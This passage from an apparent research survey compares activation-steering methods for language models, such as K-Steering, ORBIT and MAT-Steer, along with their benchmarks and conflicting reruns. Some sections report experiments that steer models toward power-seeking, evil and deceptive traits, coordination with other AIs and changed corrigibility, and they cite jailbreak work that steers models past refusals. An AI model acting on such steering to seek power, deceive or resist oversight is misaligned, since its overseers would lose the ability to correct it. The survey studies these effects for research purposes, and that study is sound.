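The gates lead by 33 points over all pairs, for several reasons. About 9 points of the lead already appear with a single attribute, where nothing can interfere. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, constant steering toward toxic text alone scored 0.6 and the gate scored 60.0, which reflects better control. The collapse in general knowledge suggests that less over-steering accounts for a large part of the rest. The difference of nearly 18 points between separate and joint gates is the best candidate for reduced interference between attributes. But separate gates cause some of that interference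 themselves by responding wrongly to each other's edits, and joint training may also benefit from examples that include the combination. Running Kang and colleagues' settings on the same 126 pairs would show how much of the lead remains.

Every combination in the two studies includes an output language, which has little reason to overlap with a behavior. Neither study tests vectors that oppose each other as strongly as Ghasemi and colleagues' vectors for "concise" and "expert" tones (cosine −0.45). Gates over fixed vectors can change only the steering strengths, so they would have to steer about 1.8 times as hard to produce the full shift along both of those vectors, which again risks over-steering.

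## K-Steering: following the gradient of a classifier

K-Steering (2025) lets the steering direction vary from token to token, whereas a gate only changes how far a token is pushed along a fixed vector. It uses a small neural network trained to recognize K attributes in an activation. For each token, it moves the activation in the direction that raises the network's scores for the wanted attributes fastest, which is the gradient of those scores with respect to the activation. Ordinary training also follows a gradient, but it changes the weights, while K-Steering changes only the activation.

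### Earlier uses of classifier gradients

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) steered GPT-2 with two kinds of attribute model: a list of words on a topic, or a one-layer classifier. Before generating each token, the method took 3 to 10 gradient steps on the stored activations that attention reads from earlier tokens, to raise the attribute's log-probability. With the word lists, human readers judged 46.9% of passages to be on topic, up from 11.1% without steering, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a scale of 1 to 5. The sentiment classifier raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79.

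Users can combine several attribute models, each with its own strength. Dathathri and colleagues show sample texts that are both political and positive, though their main experiments tested one topic or sentiment at a time. They also warn that following the gradient without a constraint soon produces unnatural text that fools the classifier. To counter this, they penalize the KL divergence from the unsteered model's predictions. K-Steering has no such penalty, so only the size of its steps limits this effect.

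*Emergent World Representations* (2022) applied the idea to a nonlinear classifier. The researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from its activations. Linear classifiers had an error rate of at least 20%, while two-layer ones reached 1.7%. The researchers then took gradient steps on the activation until the classifier's output matched a board with one square flipped. Measured against the altered board, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This is close to a test of independence, because disturbing the other squares would also have changed which moves were legal.

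A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the model does represent the board linearly if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and no single direction can represent black. With the new labels, simple vector additions worked in place of the gradient. A nonlinear classifier can therefore beat a linear one just because the labels don't match the model's representation.

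Kirch and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and steered a language model using the gradient of a nonlinear two-class classifier. K-Steering extends this approach to many classes.

### One network for all the attributes

The training data come from the model itself. A system prompt asks it to answer in a given tone, and the developers record the activation of the last token it generates, labeled with that tone. The network has three layers:

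$$f(x) = W_3\,\phi\big(W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $f_k(x)$ is the score for attribute $k$. One of the developers, Luke, in *steering language models in multiple directions*, gives the loss. For a set $T$ of wanted attributes and a set $A$ of unwanted ones, it is the mean unwanted score minus the mean wanted score:

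$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A} f_k(x) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T} f_k(x)$$

Each step moves the activation against the gradient of this loss, and later steps can be smaller:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \alpha\gamma^{j}\,\nabla L(x_j)$$

The decay rate $\gamma$ is at most 1. Most of the published experiments take a single step at a single layer.

One classifier covers every combination of its attributes. With six tones, a user can request any of the 41 sets of one to three tones without further training, whereas the jointly trained gates of Gurgurov and colleagues need a training run for each combination. But as Ghasemi and colleagues point out, the classifier ties the method to a fixed list of attributes, and adding an attribute means training again. The loss also weights all wanted attributes equally, so a user can't ask for more of one than another without changing the loss.

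### When a gradient differs from a sum of vectors

If the classifier were linear, with $f_k(x) = w_k\cdot x + b_k$, the gradient of each score would be $w_k$ for every token. K-Steering would then average the $w_k$ of the wanted attributes, subtract the average for the unwanted ones and add the result at a constant strength. Several steps would amount to one larger step.

With ReLU layers, the network is linear only within regions of activation space, so its gradient is constant inside a region and changes when the activation crosses into another. Suppose activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and humorous text comes in two kinds, wordplay near (3, 0) and sarcasm near (−3, 0), with plain text near (0, 0). The two kinds average out to (0, 0), so the CAA vector for humor is zero. A network can learn the score $\phi(x_1)+\phi(-x_1)$, which equals $|x_1|$. Its gradient is (1, 0) where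 $x_1$ is positive and (−1, 0) where $x_1$ is negative, so each token moves toward the nearer kind of humor, whereas a fixed vector would move every token in the same direction.

Now add formality as a second wanted attribute, with the second entry as its score. The table shows one step with $\alpha = 4$.

| Token | Toward humor only | Toward humor and formality |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (4.5, 0) | (2.5, 2) |
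| (−0.5, 0) | (−4.5, 0) | (−2.5, 2) |

Adding formality halves the push toward humor, although the two directions are orthogonal. The cause is that the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients:

$$\nabla\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T} f_k(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T}\nabla f_k(x)$$

A single step therefore averages the attributes' directions, just as averaging CAA vectors does. At a fixed step length, two orthogonal attributes each get 71% of the push they would get alone, and three each get 58%. A larger $\alpha$ can make up for this, but only until the text becomes incoherent. Overlapping gradients reinforce or cancel each other, as overlapping vectors do in plain addition. If the gradients differ in length, the attribute with the longest one dominates the step.

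K-Steering's loss uses raw scores, so it pushes toward a tone that is already strong as hard as toward one that is missing. Dathathri and colleagues instead follow the gradient of a log-probability, which shrinks as the attribute appears and so works like a gate for each attribute. If $p$ is the sigmoid of the score, the gradient of $\ln p$ is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score, so an attribute at 0.10 gets a factor of 0.90 and one at 0.95 gets 0.05.

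The mean of raw scores can also rise while one attribute's score falls. Starting from two scores of 0, moving to 6 and −2 improves the mean as much as moving both to 2, but the sigmoid probabilities are 0.998 and 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 for both in the second. Luke reports something like this when steering toward three tones, where one would sometimes "vanish" to almost no probability. This happened with most three-tone combinations under CAA and occasionally under K-Steering. Luke suggests that several gradient steps might bring the lost tone back. That could work if the first step moves the activation to a region where that tone's gradient is different, but the loss doesn't give more weight to a tone with a low score.

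### Removing an attribute by reflection

K-Steering has a second algorithm for steering away from attributes, which has no strength to tune. It takes the mean score of the unwanted attributes, computes its gradient $v$ at the current activation and flips the activation's component along $v$:

$$a' = a - 2\,\frac{a\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

This operation is a reflection, although the developers call it projection removal. With $v = (1, 0)$, the activation (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), and its length stays at 5. Removing the projection would give (0, 4).

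The reflection flips the component regardless of its sign, so an activation of (−3, 4), which points away from the unwanted attribute, becomes (3, 4), which points toward it. The plane of reflection also passes through the origin, while the classifier's boundary between "has the attribute" and "lacks it" can lie anywhere. ORBIT avoids the sign problem by intervening only when the projection is on the wrong side, and a similar check would be easy to add here.

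The developers compared the reflection with directional ablation, which subtracts the component along a difference-of-means vector, in Llama-3.2-3B. A language model judged whether the text had moved away from the unwanted style, how strongly, and whether it still made sense, and the developers combined these judgments into a score from 0 to 1. The reflection scored higher on 6 of 10 debate styles and averaged 0.53, against 0.49 for ablation. On six conversational tones, it tied on one and scored lower on the other five. Most of those gaps were 0.04 or less, but on the expert tone it scored 0.43 and ablation 0.70. Each test removed only one attribute, so the results don't show whether either method avoids interference between attributes.

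### Tests on tones and debate styles

To test combinations of attributes that can appear together in one answer, the developers had a language model write two sets of questions. Ghasemi and colleagues later used the first, ToneBank, for ORBIT. K-Steering's version has a sixth tone, "helpful", meaning balanced and informative. The second, DebateMix, has 978 debatable questions on subjects from economics to religious freedom, and ten rhetorical styles, such as appealing to precedent, shifting the burden of proof or reducing the opponent's argument to absurdity.

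The developers compared K-Steering with two baselines. For CAA, they averaged the vectors of the wanted attributes. Deep causal transcoding uses no labels and looks for vectors that cause large changes at a later layer, so the developers matched its vectors to attributes afterward.

They tuned the strength separately for every method and combination, which is fairer to CAA than tuning each vector alone and then combining them. They used binary search to find the largest strength at which at most one of 20 answers fell below a coherence threshold. The threshold was between 30 and 60 out of 100, which is lenient because the judge's instructions describe 50 as somewhat confused and rambling. Subbiah and colleagues required an average of 75.

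The main measure comes from another classifier, trained on activations from the model's last layer. The table shows how much steering raised the average probability this classifier gave the target attributes, compared with the unsteered model. Each cell lists CAA's gain, then K-Steering's.

| K | OLMo-2-7B, ToneBank | Llama-3.2-3B, ToneBank | Mistral-7B, ToneBank | OLMo-2-7B, DebateMix | Llama-3.2-3B, DebateMix |
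|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.09 |

K-Steering is ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is Mistral with two tones, where CAA gained 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09. However, the developers report that K-Steering beat both baselines in every setting except Mistral with three tones, where it tied with deep causal transcoding. K-Steering's DebateMix figures are also the same for OLMo and Llama in all three rows. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so one column may be a copying error.

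K-Steering's lead over CAA is largest for a single attribute, where there is no interference. Averaged over the five columns, K-Steering gains 0.42 for one attribute, 0.19 for two and 0.08 for three, while CAA gains 0.18, 0.14 and 0.04. K-Steering keeps 46% of its single-attribute gain with two attributes and 19% with three, while CAA keeps 74% and 21%. CAA's near-total failure on single debate styles in Llama slightly inflates its percentages, but K-Steering clearly doesn't keep a larger share of its gain than averaged vectors do. This fits the algebra, since a single K-Steering step averages the gradients.

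Part of the decline could be an artifact of the measure. If the classifier's probabilities for the six tones had to add up to 1, the average over three wanted tones could not exceed 0.33. Starting from an average of 1/6, the largest possible gains would be 0.83, 0.33 and 0.17 for one, two and three tones. K-Steering's gains on ToneBank in OLMo would then be 44%, 63% and 54% of the maximum, with no clear decline. The developers describe the classifier as multi-label, which normally means a separate probability for each attribute, and Luke's earlier scores near 1 for pairs of tones are possible only with separate probabilities. Still, no entry in the table exceeds these ceilings, so the table alone doesn't rule out probabilities that add up to 1, which would change how to read the decline.

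### How well the classifier's score reflects the text

K-Steering doesn't use gradients from the classifier that scores its output. But that classifier has the same design as the one that supplies the gradients, and the developers trained it the same way, on separate data. Networks with the same design and similar training data tend to learn similar quirks, so an edit that exploits a quirk of one can raise the score from the other without making the text more casual or concise. CAA doesn't optimize against a classifier, so it doesn't get this advantage.

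Reading the score at the last layer reduces this problem, because the edit's effect has to persist through the layers in between. In Luke's earlier experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, the scoring classifier read the same layer that the method edited. Probabilities for pairs of tones were mostly 0.96 or higher with K-Steering, about 0.35 or lower with CAA and about 0.1 without steering. When the classifier read the last layer, the same model gained only 0.17 with K-Steering and 0.12 with CAA. Most of the apparent lead over CAA disappeared, although the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, such as how the developers chose the layer.

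Luke's sample answers show a similar gap between score and text. When steered toward a casual tone, Qwen2-1.5B answered a question about declining mental health in full, formal sentences that recommended "self-help resources" and "mindfulness exercises". The unsteered answer was a numbered list, so steering changed the format more than the tone. Llama's answer about the heart was more convincing. It called the organ "pretty amazing", but it was also supposed to be concise and went on to list the heart's parts.

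As a check, GPT-4o-mini rated the wanted attributes in 100 generated answers per method, and the developers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For each model, dataset and K, they picked the combination of attributes on which the classifier scores for K-Steering and CAA differed most. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average rating over the five cases at each K.

| K | K-Steering | CAA | Cases where K-Steering rated higher |
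|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 2 of 5 |

The judge picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of the 15 cases, and K-Steering won all ten. At K = 3, they agreed less than half the time. K-Steering's small lead in that row comes from one pair of debate ratings in OLMo, 0.30 against 0.11, and without it CAA would lead by 0.03. The developers note that changes of less than 0.1 in the classifier's probability, which are common at K = 3, may be hard to see in the generated text. Ratings near 0.27 are also low, since the judge's instructions define 0.5 as "somewhat present". For three attributes, the text gives almost no evidence that K-Steering works better than averaged vectors.

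A mismatch between training and use may explain some of this. The classifier learns from the last token of each answer, while steering edits every token. The last token's activation can reflect the tone of the whole answer, but the first word follows only the question. The gradient of a nonlinear network depends on the activation at which it is computed, so at early tokens the method relies on gradients from regions where the classifier saw little or no data. CAA also takes its vectors from last tokens here, but a fixed vector points in the same direction at every token.

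A related problem is that every training answer has one tone, so the network has no examples of activations that are casual and cautious at once. Steering toward both means seeking high scores in a part of activation space where no training data constrain the network. Adding answers that show two tones together, as joint gate training is supposed to do, would be a natural fix.

### More layers and more steps

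The main results come from editing one layer. The developers also tried editing every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, using the gradient of a classifier trained at layer 14 for all of them. They chose six pairs of debate styles at random, steered toward one style in each pair and away from the other, and searched for the best steering strength. The scores combine success, strength and coherence, as in the reflection test.

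| Wanted style / unwanted style | CAA, all layers | K-Steering, all layers | K-Steering, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof / reduction to absurdity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Burden of proof / straw man | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Empirical evidence / reduction to absurdity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precedent / burden of proof | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Reduction to absurdity / analogy | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
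| Concession: away from, toward reduction to absurdity | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

When every layer is steered, CAA averages 0.78 and K-Steering 0.75, and each does better on two pairs. The developers call the lack of a clear winner surprising. CAA's weakness in the single-layer tests may therefore come as much from steering at only one layer, since later layers can undo a single edit, as from moving activations in a straight line.

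A nonlinear classifier should help most over several steps, because the steering direction can change as the activation enters new regions. In tests on one pair of styles, the score kept improving over as many as ten steps at strengths up to 1. At strengths between 1 and 3, it peaked after a few steps, and the best results came from two steps at 2.6 or 3.0. Higher strengths soon made the text incoherent, and the score fell to zero.

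The last column of the table shows the best multi-step results at strengths below 5, using three to eight steps. They average 0.73, slightly below a single step on all layers, so in these tests the extra steps mostly gave a similar result at a smaller strength. Computation rises in proportion to the number of steps, which kept the developers from testing more combinations. Each pair had only one wanted style, so we can't tell from these tests whether extra steps restore an attribute that averaging has diluted, which is the most important case for interference.

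### An exact match on general knowledge

The developers tested general knowledge with 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects, while steering toward every combination of one to three tones. The accuracies are percentages averaged over the combinations.

| | Unsteered | CAA: K = 1, 2, 3 | K-Steering: K = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.9 | 57.9, 57.5, 56.1 | 57.9, 57.9, 57.9 |
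| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.3 | 54.0, 52.8, 55.5 | 57.3, 57.3, 57.3 |

K-Steering matches the unsteered model in all six cases, but this is weak evidence that it spares general ability when it is actually changing the text. Six single tones and 171 questions make 1,026 answers, and a net change of even one would have shown up in the last digit. An edit strong enough to change the tone of an answer would normally flip a few answers on which the model was nearly undecided, and those flips are unlikely to cancel exactly in both models. More likely, the edit hardly affected which answer letter the model chose. That could happen if the classifier's gradient were very small at those tokens, or if the evaluation didn't apply the edit as intended.

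### Curved steering for one attribute

Two methods from 2026 also let the direction depend on the activation. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) maps activations into a smaller space with kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after a nonlinear transformation of the data. In that space, it shifts the activation along a straight line, in the direction from the mean of the bad examples to the mean of the good ones. It then maps the result back to the original space, where the line becomes a curve, and adds back the part of the activation that the smaller space can't represent.

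Raval and colleagues tested eight traits in two small models, one trait at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 points, compared with 16 for a fixed vector. But on open-ended rudeness, it raised the judge's score by 26.1 points, while the fixed vector raised it by 85.7. The fixed vector did better in five of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. In Phi-3.5-mini, fixed vectors moved none of the four multiple-choice behaviors by more than 3 points, while Curveball moved corrigibility by 93. Fixed vectors this weak may be poorly tuned, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

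Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, follow a gradient as K-Steering does, but without training a classifier. Their score for an activation $x$ is its average similarity to the good examples $b_j$ minus its average similarity to the bad examples $a_i$:

$$\Pi(x) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j k(x,b_j) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i k(x,a_i)$$

If the similarity $k$ is a dot product, the gradient of $\Pi$ is the CAA vector. With a Gaussian kernel, nearby good examples pull the activation toward them and nearby bad ones push it away, so tokens near the two kinds of humor in the earlier example would again move in opposite directions. $\Pi$ is, up to scale, the function whose averages the MMD compares. MAT-Steer trains its vectors with the MMD, whereas Abdullaev and colleagues steer with $\Pi$ directly.

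They tested steering on six behaviors in Gemma-2-9B under a system prompt that discouraged the behavior, so that steering had to work against the instructions. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behavior.

| Behavior | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Curveball | Kernel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
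| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Myopia | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.7 |

The kernel gradient beat the fixed vector by 9 to 11 points on three behaviors and by less than a point on coordination. No method moved the last two behaviors. Curveball had only a few hundred example activations to fit its curved space here. Abdullaev and colleagues note that Curveball's own experiments used 1,500 to 2,000, and the smaller sample may explain its weaker results.

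These experiments also steered one behavior at a time, so K-Steering is the only one of the three methods with evidence on combinations. Adding up kernel scores for several attributes would be simple but would average their gradients in the same way. The kernel method also rescales each step to a fixed length, which caps the total push but moves a token that already has the attribute as far as one that lacks it.

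Raval and colleagues sorted the activations for corrigibility into clusters and found that the best direction for each cluster differed substantially from the single global direction. If that holds for other attributes, two vectors that oppose each other on average, as those for "concise" and "expert" do, might be close to orthogonal at a particular token. A gradient method would then meet less interference there than plain addition does. K-Steering's classifier could be used to check this, because each attribute's score has its own gradient at every token. Measuring the cosine between those gradients would show whether following a curve avoids the conflict or only averages it more locally.

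## How much interference the methods remove when compared

In tests by their own developers, K-Steering beat averaged vectors in 14 of 15 comparisons and ORBIT beat plain addition in 17 of 18. When other researchers ran the same methods, K-Steering did much worse than plain addition and ORBIT did slightly worse. Most of these reruns come from papers that propose a rival method, and the researchers changed settings that could affect the results, so a poor result may be due to the rerun as much as to the method.

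### K-Steering on tones and traits

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced K-Steering and ToneBank, the set of questions that suit several tones. Ghasemi and colleagues ran K-Steering on five of the six tones and on the main TraitFactory traits. In GPT-4o-mini's ratings, it scored below plain addition in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in one. The table gives its geometric gain, which is positive only if every requested attribute improves. The last column gives the change in coherence from the unsteered model, averaged over the three values of K (the number of attributes).

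| Model | Benchmark | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ToneBank | 1.24 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TraitFactory | 1.09 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ToneBank | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TraitFactory | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ToneBank | 0.53 | −0.03 | −1.01 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TraitFactory | 1.79 | −0.40 | 0.01 | −4.1 |

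With two or three attributes, only one of the twelve gains is clearly positive. Ghasemi and colleagues think instruction tuning absorbs the classifier's gradient on traits such as deception. That can't be the main reason in Qwen, because K-Steering had no effect on harmless tones either. Single tones averaged 4.10 with and without it.

Coherence in Qwen didn't change. Enough strength should eventually damage the text, so the search for the largest strength that kept the text coherent probably stopped at its upper limit of 32. Gurgurov and colleagues measured median activation lengths of 66 to 100 in Qwen models and about 12 in Llama models, so a push of a given size does much less in Qwen.

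| | Oozeer and colleagues | Ghasemi and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | nonlinear, 256 hidden units | nonlinear, 128 hidden units | linear |
| Passes through the training data | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Strengths searched | about 0.1 to 1,024 | 1 to 32 | 0.02 to 0.5 |

The limit doesn't explain the results in the two Llama models. There K-Steering lowered coherence by 4 to 8 points, and pairs of tones still scored slightly below the unsteered model. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the strength to four times its calibrated value hardly changed the scores for humor plus sycophancy. A smaller classifier with a sixth of the training may have supplied poor gradients. Ghasemi and colleagues also report recording activations at the last token of the prompt, while Oozeer and colleagues used the last token of the answer.

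Both papers tested single tones in Llama-3.2-3B. K-Steering scored higher than plain addition on the developers' classifier, with gains of 0.17 and 0.12, but lower in GPT-4o-mini's ratings, at 4.59 out of 10 against 5.75. The papers differed in both settings and measure, so we can't tell from them which difference reversed the ranking.

### K-Steering and ORBIT on language pairs

Gurgurov and colleagues ran K-Steering and ORBIT on their 126 pairs of a language and a behavior, in nine models. K-Steering averaged 43.2 and ORBIT 48.2. Plain addition averaged 49.6 and jointly trained gates 82.5. The gates' lead over both K-Steering and ORBIT was statistically significant in every model.

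The version of K-Steering in this comparison used a linear classifier, which makes it equivalent to plain addition with the classifier's weights as steering vectors. It therefore lacks the changing direction that motivated K-Steering, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method Oozeer and colleagues designed.

ORBIT's listed settings include a single global plane built from averaged axes, whereas Ghasemi and colleagues compute separate axes at every place they edit. ORBIT's scores also depend heavily on the target language. It averaged 77.9 when the answer had to be in English, ahead of plain addition (70.6) and written instructions (73.3), but only 32.6 for Japanese and 22.4 for Arabic. Rotation can redirect only the part of an activation that already lies in the subspace, which may not be enough to switch the answer to Arabic, even with the additive boost.

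Results also varied widely between the models behind this average. ORBIT beat plain addition in three of the nine, by 28 points in Aya-Expanse-8B, 23 in Mistral-7B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, and lost in the other six. Gurgurov and colleagues describe their ORBIT result as consistent with its reported performance, but Ghasemi and colleagues reported that it beat plain addition almost everywhere. The two benchmarks have little in common, since one covers tones and traits and the other always includes a change of language.

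### MAT-Steer outside its own benchmarks

Ghasemi and colleagues also trained MAT-Steer on TraitFactory in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the requested traits from 0 to 10.

| | Rating, two traits | Rating, three traits | Coherence, two traits | Coherence, three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.42 | 1.71 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Plain addition | 2.04 | 2.00 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
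| K-Steering | 1.58 | 1.67 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| MAT-Steer | 1.51 | 1.78 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| ORBIT | 3.08 | 3.46 | 94.6 | 91.1 |

MAT-Steer raised the ratings by less than 0.1 and did not change coherence, so its edits were probably very small. This is unsurprising, because Nguyen and colleagues designed the method to correct occasional bad tokens. In their tests, it edited an average of 3.9 tokens in a toxic text and 0.6 in a neutral one. In TraitFactory, the goal is to add traits such as evil and deception, which ordinary answers almost entirely lack. If an evil answer counts as the good example, nearly every token of a normal answer needs correcting, and the gates would have to stay open throughout. The sparsity penalty, which helped on truthfulness questions, works against this by pushing the gates shut.

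Gurgurov and colleagues tried to include MAT-Steer in their comparison but gave up because they found its objectives hard to balance, and the second attribute often had little visible effect. They add that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general. Jiang and colleagues got it working for their MSRS paper, but in Mistral-7B it scored below CAA on all four of their tests.

Ogasawara and colleagues could not adapt the MAT-Steer code or fully reproduce its data split, so they quoted MAT-Steer's published scores and ran their own methods on the same three benchmarks, steering truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. All the scores are percentages.

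| | BBQ | Toxigen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scores from Nguyen and colleagues* | | | |
| Unsteered | 51.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MAT-Steer | 60.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| *Scores from Ogasawara and colleagues* | | | |
| Unsteered | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain addition within the steerable interval | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Positions set one after the other | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Positions set jointly | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

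The unsteered scores differ by up to 41 points, for at least two reasons. Nguyen and colleagues' main results are for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, while Ogasawara and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Ogasawara and colleagues also turned every item into a choice between two answers. For Toxigen, they paired clearly toxic texts with clearly harmless ones and dropped everything in between, which makes the test easier.

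Ogasawara and colleagues describe their gains as similar to MAT-Steer's, at about ten points, but a ten-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when fewer answers are wrong to begin with. Setting positions jointly removed 25%, 55% and 42% of the errors on the three benchmarks, while MAT-Steer removed 18%, 18% and 24%. Because the questions and models differ, neither the point gains nor the shares of errors removed show which method is better.

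The lower half of the table is more useful on its own. Plain addition barely changed the BBQ score and lowered the other two, while setting positions raised all three. Orthogonalizing first didn't help, and it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 5.5 points. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, so each benchmark probably had 200 test questions. That would make the TruthfulQA gap 11 answers, and the gaps on the other two benchmarks could easily be chance. There are no scores for one attribute steered alone, so the gains could come from better steering of each attribute and have little to do with interference.

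### Three methods on the same HelpSteer prompts

The fairest comparison of learned and training-free methods is a HelpSteer test in which Ghasemi and colleagues varied only the steering method. Each method steered Llama-3-8B toward more helpful, more coherent and less verbose answers to the same 500 prompts. The model generated at most 384 tokens per answer, always using the most likely next token. GPT-4o rated every answer from 0 to 4 using the dataset's rating guide. The researchers ran MSRS and MAT-Steer from their developers' released code.

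| | Unsteered | MSRS | MAT-Steer | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 3.468 | 3.264 | 3.228 | 3.474 |
| Coherence (higher is better) | 3.682 | 3.478 | 3.456 | 3.764 |
| Verbosity (lower is better) | 2.706 | 2.714 | 2.894 | 2.504 |

ORBIT, tested here without its boost, was the only method that didn't make any average worse. It raised average helpfulness by only 0.006, a total of three rating points over 500 answers, so in effect it improved two of the three qualities. MSRS and MAT-Steer both lowered helpfulness and coherence by at least 0.2. MAT-Steer also made the answers longer, although its training examples favored short ones.

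MAT-Steer won most of its HelpSteer comparisons in the original paper, which doesn't contradict the rerun. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with nine other methods, but published no win rate against the unsteered model. MAT-Steer won 67.59% of comparisons against written examples and 74.35% against merged fine-tuned models. They counted a win whenever the average of all five ratings was higher, and treated a rating of 3 or 4 as good for every quality, including verbosity and complexity. Longer answers could therefore win in the original comparisons, but the rerun reversed the goal for verbosity.

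Some choices in the rerun may have hurt the two learned methods. Both were trained on answers from the dataset, selected by their human ratings, while ORBIT took its directions from contrasting prompts. If the dataset's answers are weaker than what Llama-3-8B writes unaided, learning to match them would lower the scores. MAT-Steer also used the layer that was best for a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. However, the researchers chose MAT-Steer's strength on 48 prompts that were also in the test, which should have helped it a little.

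This test also has no scores for steering one quality at a time, so a drop in helpfulness could come from steering for brevity, which would be interference, or from a helpfulness edit that didn't work.

### Who chooses the benchmark

In nearly every comparison, the researchers' own method came first. This can happen without cheating, because researchers test a method on the kind of task they developed it on, with settings they know well. TraitFactory suits ORBIT because the unsteered model shows almost none of the traits, and TruthfulQA suits a method that corrects errors. The language pairs suit gates trained on completions in the target language, and Gurgurov and colleagues trained new gates for every pair but tuned ORBIT only by choosing among ten boost strengths.

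Two studies are less exposed to this problem. Bhandari and colleagues tested forms of orthogonalization they had not invented and found small benefits. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining vectors without proposing a new one, and every method lost a large part of the effect. Plain addition, the baseline in most of these papers, is the only method with results from many independent teams.

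### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

Nguyen and colleagues report multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on the number of options and how well the unsteered model does. Ogasawara and colleagues mainly report sensitivity, which has no upper limit. Ghasemi and colleagues use ratings from 0 to 10, and Gurgurov and colleagues use a harmonic mean of success rates. No formula converts one of these measures into another.

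K-Steering's classifier probabilities are the hardest to interpret. Oozeer and colleagues specify a softmax output layer, so the probabilities for all the attributes add up to 1, and their scoring classifier has the same design. The largest possible gain therefore shrinks as more tones are requested, which alone could explain why K-Steering's gains fall in OLMo-2-7B.

Ratings by a language model are easier to understand but not very stable. When Ghasemi and colleagues had a second judge re-score one full set of answers, its trait ratings correlated at 0.775 with the first judge's and its coherence scores at 0.860. The unsteered Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.9 for coherence on pairs of traits in the main evaluation and 97.7 in the separate run that included MAT-Steer. ORBIT's score for three traits was 3.83 in one run and 3.46 in the other. The gains over the unsteered model agreed much better, to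 within about 0.2 points for every method, so comparing gains from a single run is safer than comparing absolute scores.

Ghasemi and colleagues report conflicting figures for pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B. In their text, 57% of the targeted traits improved with ORBIT, 32% with plain addition and 17% with K-Steering, but in their table the figures are 81%, 42% and 23%. The methods rank in the same order in both.

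The share of an attribute's single-vector effect that remains when several attributes are steered at once comes closest to a common scale, because it has no units. Few studies report it. Jiang and colleagues do for MSRS, but Nguyen and colleagues don't for MAT-Steer, and Scalena and colleagues don't for Dynamic Activation Composition. For ORBIT and K-Steering, readers can calculate it only from averages over all single attributes, all pairs and all triples. The ratio also favors weak methods, because a method that barely changes an attribute when steering it alone has little effect for interference to remove.

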